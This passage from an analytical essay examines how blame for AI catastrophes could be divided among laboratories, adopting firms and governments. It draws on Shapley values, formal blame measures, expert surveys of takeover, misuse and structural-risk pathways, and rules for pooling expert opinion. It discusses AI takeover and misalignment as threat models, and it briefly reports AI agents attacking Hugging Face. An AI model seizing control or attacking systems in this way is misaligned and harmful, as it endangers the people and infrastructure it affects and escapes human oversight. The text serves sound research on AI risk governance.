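Friedenberg and Halpern consider it a problem that each individual's blame is close to zero when the group is clearly to blame. Nor can we blame the fishermen for unreasonable beliefs, since each correctly predicted what the others would do.

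The fishermen bear equal shares because they play equal roles, but the parties in the Production Web play different roles. Suppose a catastrophe occurs if at least one of five developers sells automation software and at least ten of 100 companies adopt it. All five developers sell it and all 100 companies adopt it, so no single developer or company could have prevented the catastrophe. The Shapley value still gives each developer about 12% and each company about 0.4%. It averages over every order in which the parties could join, and in about 60% of orders at least ten companies join before the first developer, whose arrival then completes the conditions for catastrophe. If only one developer sold the software, it would bear about 90%.

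A structural catastrophe can therefore still have a few contributors who bear much more responsibility than the rest. The figures depend heavily on how much adoption the catastrophe requires. If all 100 companies had to adopt the software, the developers' combined share would be almost nothing. Anyone claiming that structural risk spreads responsibility thinly would first have to estimate that threshold, which is hard to do in advance.

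### When cooperation is expensive

The fishermen could have saved the fish by acting together, so Friedenberg and Halpern assess what the group could have done and how difficult it would have been. In plain terms, their formula is:

group blame = avoidable risk × (N − added cost) / N

The avoidable risk is how much some alternative would have reduced the probability of the disaster. The added cost is how much more that alternative would have cost the group than what it did, including the effort of organising the alternative. N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how strongly cost counts as an excuse. If several alternatives were available, the group's blame is the highest result among them.

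Suppose an agreement to limit fishing would have reduced the risk by 50 percentage points, and N, the value that costs are measured against, is 100. If the agreement had a cost of 20, group blame is 0.50 × (100 − 20)/100, or 0.40. If it had a cost of 90, perhaps because no two fishermen speak the same language, group blame is only 0.05. Among 100 fishermen in equal positions, each one's Shapley value falls from 0.004 to 0.0005. Having many fishermen spreads the blame out, and a high cost of cooperation also reduces the total, so much of the blame is assigned to nobody.

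Group blame may not fall so far if a less costly measure was available. If a voluntary limit would have cut the risk by 20 points and added a cost of 10, group blame is 0.18, even though the full agreement would have cost 90. Likewise, laboratories that found a complete pause too costly could still be to blame for not agreeing on a smaller measure.

A member's blame doesn't always fall when cooperation requires more sacrifice or is less effective. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a seven-person committee that fails to pass a bill because five members vote no. One of the five thinks each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could have raised those chances by applying social pressure. Given those beliefs, the group's blame is about 0.39 and hers is about 0.073. If she had thought the pressure would be less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317, but hers would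 rise to 0.079 because her vote would matter more. Her blame would also rise, to 0.120, if changing her vote had required much less sacrifice.

A member who votes yes still bears blame of about 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. A careful laboratory would similarly bear some blame if it did not try to persuade its rivals or the government.

Cooper, whose view Friedenberg and Halpern discuss, compares collective responsibility to the flavour of a good stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and can't always be divided proportionally among them. On this view, a group could bear a blame of 0.40 even if there is no correct way to divide it among the members.

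### The dispute over slowing down together

The formula takes the cost of cooperation as given, but people help create that cost. A dispute among AI companies, their customers and the US government shows how much this can matter.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with his proposals the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. They alleged an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according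 to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their argument that companies may not "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". But acting individually leaves each company in the fisherman's position, where stopping alone is costly and may achieve little. The complaint cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The subscribers reasonably worry about a private agreement among rivals, which could protect the companies' profits as well as the public. They also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

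Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, agrees in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, and points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighs whether safety cooperation among competitors fits within existing antitrust law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

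Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and that the administration saw this as an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.

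Suppose that fear of antitrust law accounts for 70 of the 90 units of cost in the earlier example, and that government guidance would remove that fear. The laboratories alone then have a group blame of 0.05, while the laboratories and the government together have 0.40. If the government could not have achieved anything without the laboratories, the Shapley value gives the laboratories 0.225 and the government 0.175. Adding the government raises the laboratories' blame because they could have reached an agreement at a lower cost with its help. If the government could instead have imposed the same slowdown alone at a cost of 40, it bears 0.325 and the laboratories bear 0.075.

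If Miller is right, however, most of the 70 units may be imaginary, and the laboratories could have cooperated without a waiver at a cost of about 20. If the government could have added nothing, the laboratories would bear the whole 0.40. This disagreement about antitrust law could therefore change their blame by a factor of eight.

The formula also doesn't account for where the cost came from. Critch and Russell compare the AI industry to the oil industry, which people built but now find hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies have interfered with regulation. A laboratory that had similarly lobbied against safety rules could then cite their absence as a reason cooperation was too expensive. The obvious correction is to count the lobbying as a separate contribution to the risk.

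It is also hard to decide whose costs to count. The formula includes only costs to the group under judgment, so it leaves out subscribers who would get slower progress for the same price. Including them would raise the cost of a slowdown and reduce the laboratories' blame. But if the companies' critics are right that cooperation would protect the leading laboratories from competition, cooperating would cost those laboratories very little, and they would have a poor excuse for not doing it.

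### Duties without shares

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposes a way to think about such cases without dividing up blame, using the example of clothes made in sweatshops. A factory owner who breaks the law or abuses workers is liable in the ordinary way. But retailers, investors and shoppers also take part in the system that makes such factories profitable, usually without breaking any rule. Young argues that taking part gives them a forward-looking responsibility to help change the system, which they can fulfil only by acting with others.

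Such a duty doesn't shrink as the number of participants grows, even though adding investors and voters reduces each developer's Shapley value. It does vary from person to person, and Young suggests four grounds for deciding what each person should do and how much. The last column of the table applies them to gradual disempowerment.

| Ground | Question | Who has the stronger duty |
|---|---|---|
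| Power | Who can change the system? | Governments, leading developers, large investors |
| Privilege | Who benefits from it? | Investors, developers, firms that profit from automation |
| Interest | Who most needs it to change? | Workers whom AI may replace, and eventually almost everyone |
| Collective ability | Who can already act together? | Governments, unions, shareholder groups, and developers as far as the law allows |

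Power and privilege bring much of the duty back to developers, investors and governments. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed also rated developers and governments as highly responsible. But this is a much larger group than the single laboratory people usually imagine in a takeover, and the other two grounds extend the duty further. Young thought that even sweatshop workers share responsibility, because they have the greatest interest in change and know the conditions best. Workers who lose their jobs to AI might have a similar duty to organise, though with much less power to succeed.

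Friedenberg and Halpern's approach can concentrate responsibility more sharply. Suppose two of the fishermen own the harbour and could together enforce the fishing limit at a cost of 20, while nobody else could arrange anything. A group's blame is 0.40 if it includes both owners and 0 otherwise. Each owner's Shapley value is 0.20, and the other 98 fishermen get 0, although they overfished too. On Young's account, the 98 would still have a duty to press the owners to act.

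The duty would also differ between actors. For governments, it might include building the oversight that Kasirzadeh recommends for accumulating risks, in which separate bodies monitor different sectors and share signs that disruptions are adding up. Kasirzadeh would combine this with centralised oversight of the most advanced AI. For developers, the antitrust dispute directly affects their collective ability. If the law does prevent a joint slowdown, they could still ask regulators for guidance and support binding rules. A high cost reduces blame in Friedenberg and Halpern's formula, but on Young's account it may only change what the duty requires.

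Young's account provides no numbers, so it can't be used to decide how to split a compensation bill. In the foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Martha Nussbaum objects that a purely forward-looking duty lets people off too easily. She argues that if someone had a duty to act and did nothing, others should eventually be able to blame them for it.

Young's account also leaves unclear when the duty would begin, since it applies to structures that are already unjust. In the Production Web, living standards rise at first, and most workers who lose their jobs are well paid to leave. People have the most power to change course during those years, but few have an obvious interest in doing so. By the time nearly everyone has that interest, the companies no longer need them. To be useful, the duty has to begin early and fall mainly on those who can see the danger and have the power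 to act on it.

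## How likely experts think each pathway is, and why they disagree

A few laboratories may bear most of the responsibility for AI risk if takeover is by far the most likely pathway, but the firms and governments that adopt AI bear much more of it if structural risk is more likely. Dividing responsibility in advance therefore requires a weight for each pathway, which is the probability that a catastrophe, if one occurs, happens through that pathway. Experts have given many probabilities that look like these weights, but they disagree widely and have often answered different questions.

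### Similar medians, different opinions

In August 2020, 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers who received an online survey answered a question very close to this one. They had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely it was to have happened in each of these ways:

- A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
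- Several AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- A war happens that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.

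The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Few researchers rated the five about equally likely, even though the medians were similar. Suppose three people divide 100% among three scenarios, and answer 70/20/10, 10/70/20 and 20/10/70. The median for every scenario is 20%, though each person strongly favours one of them. The medians also sum to only 60%. In the real survey they summed to between 70% and 82.5%, short of 100%, so they didn't match any one person's answers.

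Nearly all respondents (96%) gave at least one scenario a probability of 10% or less. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because someone with fairly even views could do the same when dividing 100% among six options. The spread of the answers is better evidence. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more. For the scenario with a single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. Depending on the scenario, answers differed from the mean by an average of 9 to 18 percentage points. If the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the average difference would have been about 28 points.

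They were also unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

The median respondent put 50% on the first three scenarios combined, all of which involve misaligned systems. But only the first clearly describes a takeover by one system. The second could involve several developers' systems, and the third looks more like structural risk. So a respondent who gave all three a high probability might still not have thought one laboratory would be responsible.

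### Five-year estimates from 272 experts

The largest recent source of estimates by type of risk is the Delphi study that Saeri and colleagues ran from September to November 2025 and published in June 2026. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only risks in areas they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

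For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the 24 risks. The last column shows how many participants claimed expertise in each risk.

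| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic efforts | Experts in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |

The order of the risks is uncertain. The 95% interval for power centralisation, for example, runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes all the other figures in that column. The relative sizes of the risks also depend on what governments and companies do. With pragmatic efforts, the estimate for competitive dynamics falls by more than half, but the estimate for power centralisation falls by only about two-fifths. The experts may have had different policies in mind, because the survey's description of these efforts was deliberately brief.

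### Why these percentages are not pathway weights

Dividing each figure by the total gives weights that depend on how the risks are classified. The figures without new safeguards sum to about 94, and power centralisation and competitive dynamics, counted as structural risk, get a combined 37%. But "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures. If all of it counts as misuse, misuse gets 45% and takeover 18%, but if all of it counts as takeover, the same estimates give misuse 22% and takeover 41%.

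The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two figures counts some catastrophes twice. Competitive dynamics is mostly a cause of other disasters. If a race leads a laboratory to release a misaligned system that then takes over, the event could count under competitive dynamics, misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

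The figures also don't show how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If they tended to occur together, the probability could be far lower. The survey didn't cover this, but Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated.

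Finally, the definition of catastrophe covers everything from a financial loss of just over $100 billion to human extinction. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that went well overall. Such a loss may be a good reason to worry about unemployment, but it is little evidence of how humanity might permanently lose control.

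### Other estimates from 2026

Many well-known estimates don't distinguish between pathways. People often give a single number, their "p(doom)", for the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Two people could both say 25% even if one expected a takeover and the other gradual disempowerment.

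*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from language models, which were asked a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It uses several categories for the source of the risk, and these also overlap. "Malicious use" includes deliberately spreading uncontrolled AI agents, which could end in a takeover. "AI race" includes both autonomous weapons and companies that come to depend on automation. Models learn largely from what people have written, so their answers probably repeat human opinion more than they add independent evidence.

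### Why the responsibility ratings vary so little

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave general-purpose developers high responsibility ratings for nearly all 24 risks. If the pathway matters as much as it seemed to in the worked examples, we might expect developers to score much lower for unemployment than for misalignment.

The scale itself explains some of this. Each rating combines obligation, capability and causal influence, so a large difference in causal influence can change the rating only slightly. For example, an expert might score developers 5 on all three for misalignment, but lower only causal influence to 2 for unemployment, because employers decide whether to replace their staff. If the expert averages the three scores, the overall rating falls only from 5 to 4.

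The experts' written comments vary more from risk to risk. On unemployment, one argued that the makers of automation are no more responsible for lost jobs than solar panel manufacturers are for laid-off coal miners. On weapons and cyberattacks, another held the organisations that deploy AI primarily responsible, because they run the networks and respond to incidents. On misalignment, a third said only governments can efficiently defuse a race. Saeri and colleagues chose the published comments partly for their distinct reasoning, so the comments don't show how common each view was.

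Experts also disagreed about what it means for governments to be responsible. One rated governance actors as only minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that judges aren't responsible for the crimes that come before them. Most gave governance actors a high rating, perhaps because they were thinking about who should act. More data would not settle this disagreement, which Saeri and colleagues describe as largely normative.

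### Accident, misuse or neither?

Experts give different probabilities partly because they draw the boundaries between pathways differently. The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), objects to the common practice of dividing existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. He argues that calling a disaster an accident excuses developers who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that somebody wanted to destroy the world. Hardly anybody wants that, he argues, but many people will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. Krueger considers most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change. Even stories about a single system that kills everyone tend to include a race in which developers cut corners.

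Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already argued that some risks fit neither category. Krueger's post also led to a dispute about blame, because several people who replied thought "accident" had nearly the opposite effect. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind safety paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

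Steven Byrnes wanted to keep distinguishing systems that do what their designers intended from systems that don't. The distinction helps explain takeover to newcomers, who often assume that any talk of AI killing everyone must be about a malicious user. But Byrnes thought accident and misuse were poor categories. If two countries use obedient AI systems to fight a war and everyone dies in the crossfire, the systems did what their operators wanted, and neither country need be a "bad actor".

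Pathway weights are hardest to assign when a case combines misuse and accident. Rob Bensinger considered someone who tries to use AI to become a dictator but fails to align it. Bensinger would call the result an accident, because the person's aims make no difference if the system doesn't follow them. Another expert could reasonably call it misuse, because the person's attempt led to the disaster.

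The table shows how much this can matter. Two experts imagine the same 100 possible catastrophes and agree about how each would happen, but one classifies them by their final step and the other by what started them.

| What happens | Number | By final step | By what set it in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory hurried by its rivals loses control of a system | 40 | Takeover | Structural |
| A laboratory under no such pressure loses control of a system | 20 | Takeover | Takeover |
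| A would-be dictator's system seizes power for itself | 15 | Takeover | Misuse |
| Attackers use AI to kill millions of people | 15 | Misuse | Misuse |
| People gradually hand over control | 10 | Structural | Structural |

The first expert gives takeover a weight of 75%, misuse 15% and structural risk 10%. The second gives takeover 20%, misuse 30% and structural risk 50%. They would appear to disagree sharply in a survey, though they expect the same things to happen. Asking them about the five detailed cases would be better for apportionment, since each case has its own contributors. For example, if competition leads a laboratory to rush, its rivals share responsibility for its failure whichever label the failure gets.

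### Different horizons and no track record

Some pathways take longer than others, so their weights depend on the period considered. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from misuse is 4% by 2030 and 10% by 2100, while the chance from structural risk is 1% by 2030 and 15% by 2100. If only one of the two can happen, structural risk has a weight of 20% over the shorter period and 60% over the longer one. Saeri and colleagues chose five years so that experts could draw on trends they could already observe. That was sensible, but such a short period probably makes gradual disempowerment look less important than it would over a century. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that takeover could happen long after the first AGI, because a later system might be misaligned even if the first was not.

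The estimates also depend on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, a hundred times the number in the Delphi study. Forecasters in earlier tournaments, one of which used a threshold of 800 million deaths, gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. A higher threshold lowers every estimate, but probably not equally. It would exclude most cyberattacks and hardly any takeovers, so takeover would make up a larger share of the risk.

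Even experts who agree on the question have little evidence for answering it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why the uncertainty is so large. There is little historical data on AI, outside researchers often can't examine the most important models, and developers train those models without fully understanding how they work. A model's behaviour in a laboratory is also limited evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

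These problems affect some pathways more than others. Cybercrime already has victims and estimated costs, but nobody has observed a takeover. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation than about risks with clearer precedents. Some participants doubted that AI systems have goals of their own. Another expected that by 2030 models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which could make a misaligned model capable of a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. The last round ended eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the estimates for misalignment predate some of the most relevant evidence.

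The experts may also be too worried. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues, and each expert rated the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. But people who have forecast elections or wars well may not be as good at forecasting a kind of event that has never happened.

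### When one pathway leads to another

Most pathway estimates also treat the pathways as separate, even though a change in one can make another more or less likely. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook these dependencies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives several examples: competition may weaken safeguards, dependence on AI may leave people with fewer ways to intervene, and a catastrophe may speed up disempowerment.

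The paper separates existential outcomes that involve a catastrophe from those that don't. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe and, if one happens, a 90% chance that humanity avoids an existential outcome. Catastrophes then add two percentage points of existential risk. If gradual disempowerment without any catastrophe adds another three, it accounts for 60% of the existential risk, even though a survey about catastrophes might miss it completely. When disempowerment follows a catastrophe, blaming the catastrophe still requires evidence that it contributed, because people might have been about to lose control anyway.

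Progress against one pathway can also make another more dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many techniques for aligning AI reduce the risk of AI takeover but plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its operators want would be far more useful to someone who wants to rule the world, because they can't carry out a long plan with one that keeps pursuing its own goals.

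Developers currently use human feedback to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness training is meant to prevent misuse, but a small amount of further training can undo it. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to an attacker. A malicious developer, or someone who stole the weights, could use the same techniques to align a model with malicious goals.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think that this forces a choice between risking takeover and risking misuse. A system aligned with the interests of everyone whose welfare matters would have no outsiders to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a dictator's plans. But a partly aligned system might instead help with one devastating attack and still be capable of taking over. To reduce the risk of misuse, they recommend good governance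 above all, along with making models harder to manipulate and developing ways to control them.

The trade-off can make experts disagree about the weights even when they agree about how AI works. Suppose that without better alignment techniques there is a 10% chance of takeover and a 3% chance of catastrophic misuse, and that better techniques would change these to 4% and 6%. If the two outcomes can't both happen, the techniques reduce the total risk from 13% to 10% and the weight of takeover from 77% to 40%. An expert who expects alignment research to fail and one who expects it to succeed would therefore disagree about which pathway is more likely.

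The misuse in this argument could also be the work of a few people who control the only sufficiently powerful system, which is very different from attacks by thousands of criminals who can choose among many models. If those few people ran the company that built the system, the developer and the attacker would be the same, and responsibility could be as concentrated as in a takeover. The Delphi study's category for weapons and cyberattacks includes both state weapons programmes and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools, so even a precise probability for it wouldn't show whether responsibility for misuse is likely to be concentrated or dispersed.

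## Dividing responsibility when the pathway probabilities are disputed

A regulator or insurer who wants to divide responsibility for AI risk in advance needs one set of shares covering takeover, misuse and structural risk, but disagreement about the probabilities makes those shares hard to set. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who concentrates on an AI system seizing control because that seems to him the most plausible existential risk from AI. Ord adds that experts disagree about whether the greatest danger is such a takeover, a slow slide into an AI-controlled future, or deliberate misuse.

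### The weighted-share formula

If everyone agreed on the pathway weights, the calculation would be simple. Multiply a contributor's share in each pathway by the weight of that pathway, then add the results:

overall share = (takeover weight × takeover share) + (misuse weight × misuse share) + (structural weight × structural share)

Because the weights sum to one and the shares within each pathway sum to one, the overall shares do too. The formula assumes that a catastrophe would come by exactly one pathway and that nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that a weighted average is the correct way to combine probabilities when one of several alternative cases applies, and the same reasoning works for shares. A weighted average suits Shapley values particularly well because they are additive. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent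 Systems* (2026) uses this property to break a complicated measure of risk into parts and attribute each part separately.

The next table applies the formula to an invented example. The leader is the most capable laboratory, the follower is a rival close behind it, and the open-weight developer publishes its models' weights. "Everyone else" includes attackers, firms that adopt AI, investors and governments. Observer X gives takeover a weight of 70%, misuse 20% and structural risk 10%. Observer Y gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. X and Y agree on each actor's share within each pathway.

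| Contributor | Takeover | Misuse | Structural risk | Overall, X's weights | Overall, Y's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 80% | 15% | 15% | 60.5% | 21.5% |
| Follower | 15% | 15% | 10% | 14.5% | 12% |
| Open-weight developer | 5% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Everyone else | 0% | 40% | 70% | 15% | 54% |

X's weights give the leader a share of 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 15, or 60.5%. That is nearly three times the 21.5% that Y's weights give, although X and Y would agree about who was responsible for any particular catastrophe. The follower's share hardly changes, because it is between 10% and 15% in every pathway.

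The leader bears 15% in both misuse and structural risk, so its overall share is 15% plus 65 percentage points times the takeover weight. That share can be calculated without settling whether misuse is more likely than structural risk. The open-weight developer's share is the same in takeover and structural risk, so its overall share depends only on the misuse weight.

X and Y might also disagree about the shares within a pathway. If the follower's competition turned out to account for more of the takeover risk, lowering the leader's share of that risk by ten points, the leader's overall share would fall by seven points for X but only one for Y. Someone who thinks takeover is unlikely therefore has little reason to argue about how to divide responsibility for it.

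### Whose beliefs should supply the weights?

Chockler and Halpern use the same kind of average for their degree of blame. They weight a person's degree of responsibility in each situation by the probability that person gave the situation before acting. Suppose Suzy is about to throw a rock at a bottle. She thinks there is a 1/4 chance that Billy has already broken it, a 1/4 chance that her rock and his will hit it together, and a 1/2 chance that only hers will break it. Her degrees of responsibility in these cases are 0, 1/2 and 1, so her degree of blame is (1/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 1/2) + (1/2 × 1) = 5/8.

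Unlike overall shares, degrees of blame need not sum to one, because degrees of responsibility need not either. Degrees of blame also depend on what the person acting believes. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that one of them has a live bullet and nine have blanks. If each thinks that all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The one who has it has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. Halpern, who describes blame as a "subjective notion", adds that a marksman who was wrongly certain of having the live bullet would have a degree of blame of 1 for a death he did not cause.

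The probabilities need not come from a contributor's actual beliefs. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor didn't know about the side effect, the degree of blame is 0 when calculated from the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer could reply that the medical literature documents the danger, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high when calculated from what the doctor should have believed. The doctor's beliefs after the death would give a third figure, because the death is evidence about the drug. Different legal theories have used each of these three sets of beliefs.

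For the leader in the example, the choice between the beliefs it had and the beliefs it should have had could matter as much as the dispute between X and Y. Suppose it sincerely gave takeover a weight of 5% when it released its system, but its own tests should have persuaded a careful reader to give 40%. Its overall share of responsibility is 18.25% with the first weight and 41% with the second. If its system then takes over, its share is 80%.

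Blaming a developer according to its actual beliefs would reward it for not running tests, so what it should have believed is a better basis for blame. Somebody must still decide what a careful developer would conclude, and X and Y might both have read all the evidence carefully. This standard also makes blame specific to each party, because an adopting firm can't be expected to know what a laboratory's private tests revealed.

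Parties dividing a bill must all use the same weights, or their shares may not add up to 100%. Suppose each of the four parties could choose between X's weights and Y's. The leader would accept 21.5% and the follower 12%, both using Y's weights. The open-weight developer would accept 10% and everyone else 15%, both using X's. Together they would accept only 58.5% of the responsibility.

### The order of averaging

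A regulator who trusts X and Y equally could average their results, which gives the leader 41%, but this doesn't account for how likely each observer thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose X puts the total risk at 20% and Y puts it at 5%.

| | X | Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 14% | 0.5% | 7.25% |
| Misuse | 4% | 1.5% | 2.75% |
| Structural risk | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Total | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |

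Dividing the last column by its total gives weights of 58%, 22% and 20%, which make the leader's share 52.7%. Averaging the probabilities first gives X four times as much influence as Y, because X thinks a catastrophe is four times as likely. If a rule imposed a duty on any company that bore more than half the responsibility, whether the rule applied to the leader would depend on which average was taken first.

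Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, uses a disease example to explain why the order of averaging opinions and updating on evidence can matter. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob remains certain that it is severe. Averaging their new opinions gives each possibility a 50% chance. Averaging their original opinions and then ruling out "no outbreak" gives a mild outbreak only about a 9% chance.

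Yang argues that the two orders should sometimes give different answers, though many theorists have wanted them to agree. Alice thought an outbreak unlikely, so the outbreak is evidence that she is a poor predictor, and anyone who sees only her new opinion misses that evidence. Yang proposes the weaker requirement that the orders agree when the experts gave the same probability to every possibility that the news rules out. X and Y would meet that condition if they agreed about the total risk, and both methods would then give the leader 41%.

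Once a catastrophe has happened, Yang's reasoning favours putting the leader's share at 52.7%, since X gave the catastrophe four times the probability that Y did. Even beforehand, someone who thinks X and Y are equally likely to be right should expect the leader to account for about 6.6 of the 12.5 percentage points of risk, which is also 52.7%.

There are still practical reasons to prefer 41%. X and Y may have given different totals because they set different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe, in which case X's larger total doesn't make X a better judge of the pathways. An observer could also gain influence by exaggerating the total. If X raised theirs from 20% to 80%, the leader's share would rise to 58.2%. And respondents to some surveys, including the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, were asked only how a catastrophe would have happened if there was one,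 so an analyst who relies on those surveys has no totals to average.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The calculations so far all use linear pooling, which averages the observers' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, takes the geometric mean of their probabilities for each pathway and rescales the results to sum to one. With two observers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so takeover gets the square root of 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.265. Misuse and structural risk get about 0.245 each. Rescaling gives weights of 35.1% for takeover and 32.5% each for misuse and structural risk, which makes the leader's share 37.8%.

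X's and Y's totals make no difference to this result. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes the property that explains why. If everyone rules out the same possibilities, the pooled probabilities of the rest keep the same ratios to one another. The regulator can therefore rule out "no catastrophe" before or after pooling and get the same result. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, see this as protection against manipulation. When the order matters, someone with relevant information can influence the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose it. A laboratory with unpublished incidents would often be in that position.

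Unlike linear pooling, logarithmic pooling can produce a result outside the range of the opinions it combines. In the example, it gives misuse a weight of 32.5%, though X gives it 20% and Y gives it 30%. The open-weight developer ends up with 13.1% of the responsibility, more than either observer thinks it should bear. Yang proves that a rule must adopt one expert's opinion if it makes the order irrelevant, respects every unanimous preference and responds sensibly when all the experts become more optimistic.

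Logarithmic pooling can also give a single sceptic great influence. If Y lowered takeover's weight from 10% to 1% and kept the ratio of misuse to structural risk the same, the leader's share would fall from 37.8% to 24.1% under logarithmic pooling, but only from 41% to 38.1% under linear pooling. If Y gave takeover no chance, its weight under logarithmic pooling would be zero however confident X was.

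The amount of detail in the question can also change the result. Suppose the regulator divides takeover into cases where rivals hurried the laboratory and cases where they didn't. X splits their 70% into 60% and 10%, while Y splits their 10% into 1% and 9%. Their totals for takeover are unchanged, but its pooled weight falls from 35.1% to 26% because they disagree about the details. Anyone who wanted to reduce the leader's share could ask for more such distinctions. Dietrich and List point out that linear pooling can't be manipulated in this way.

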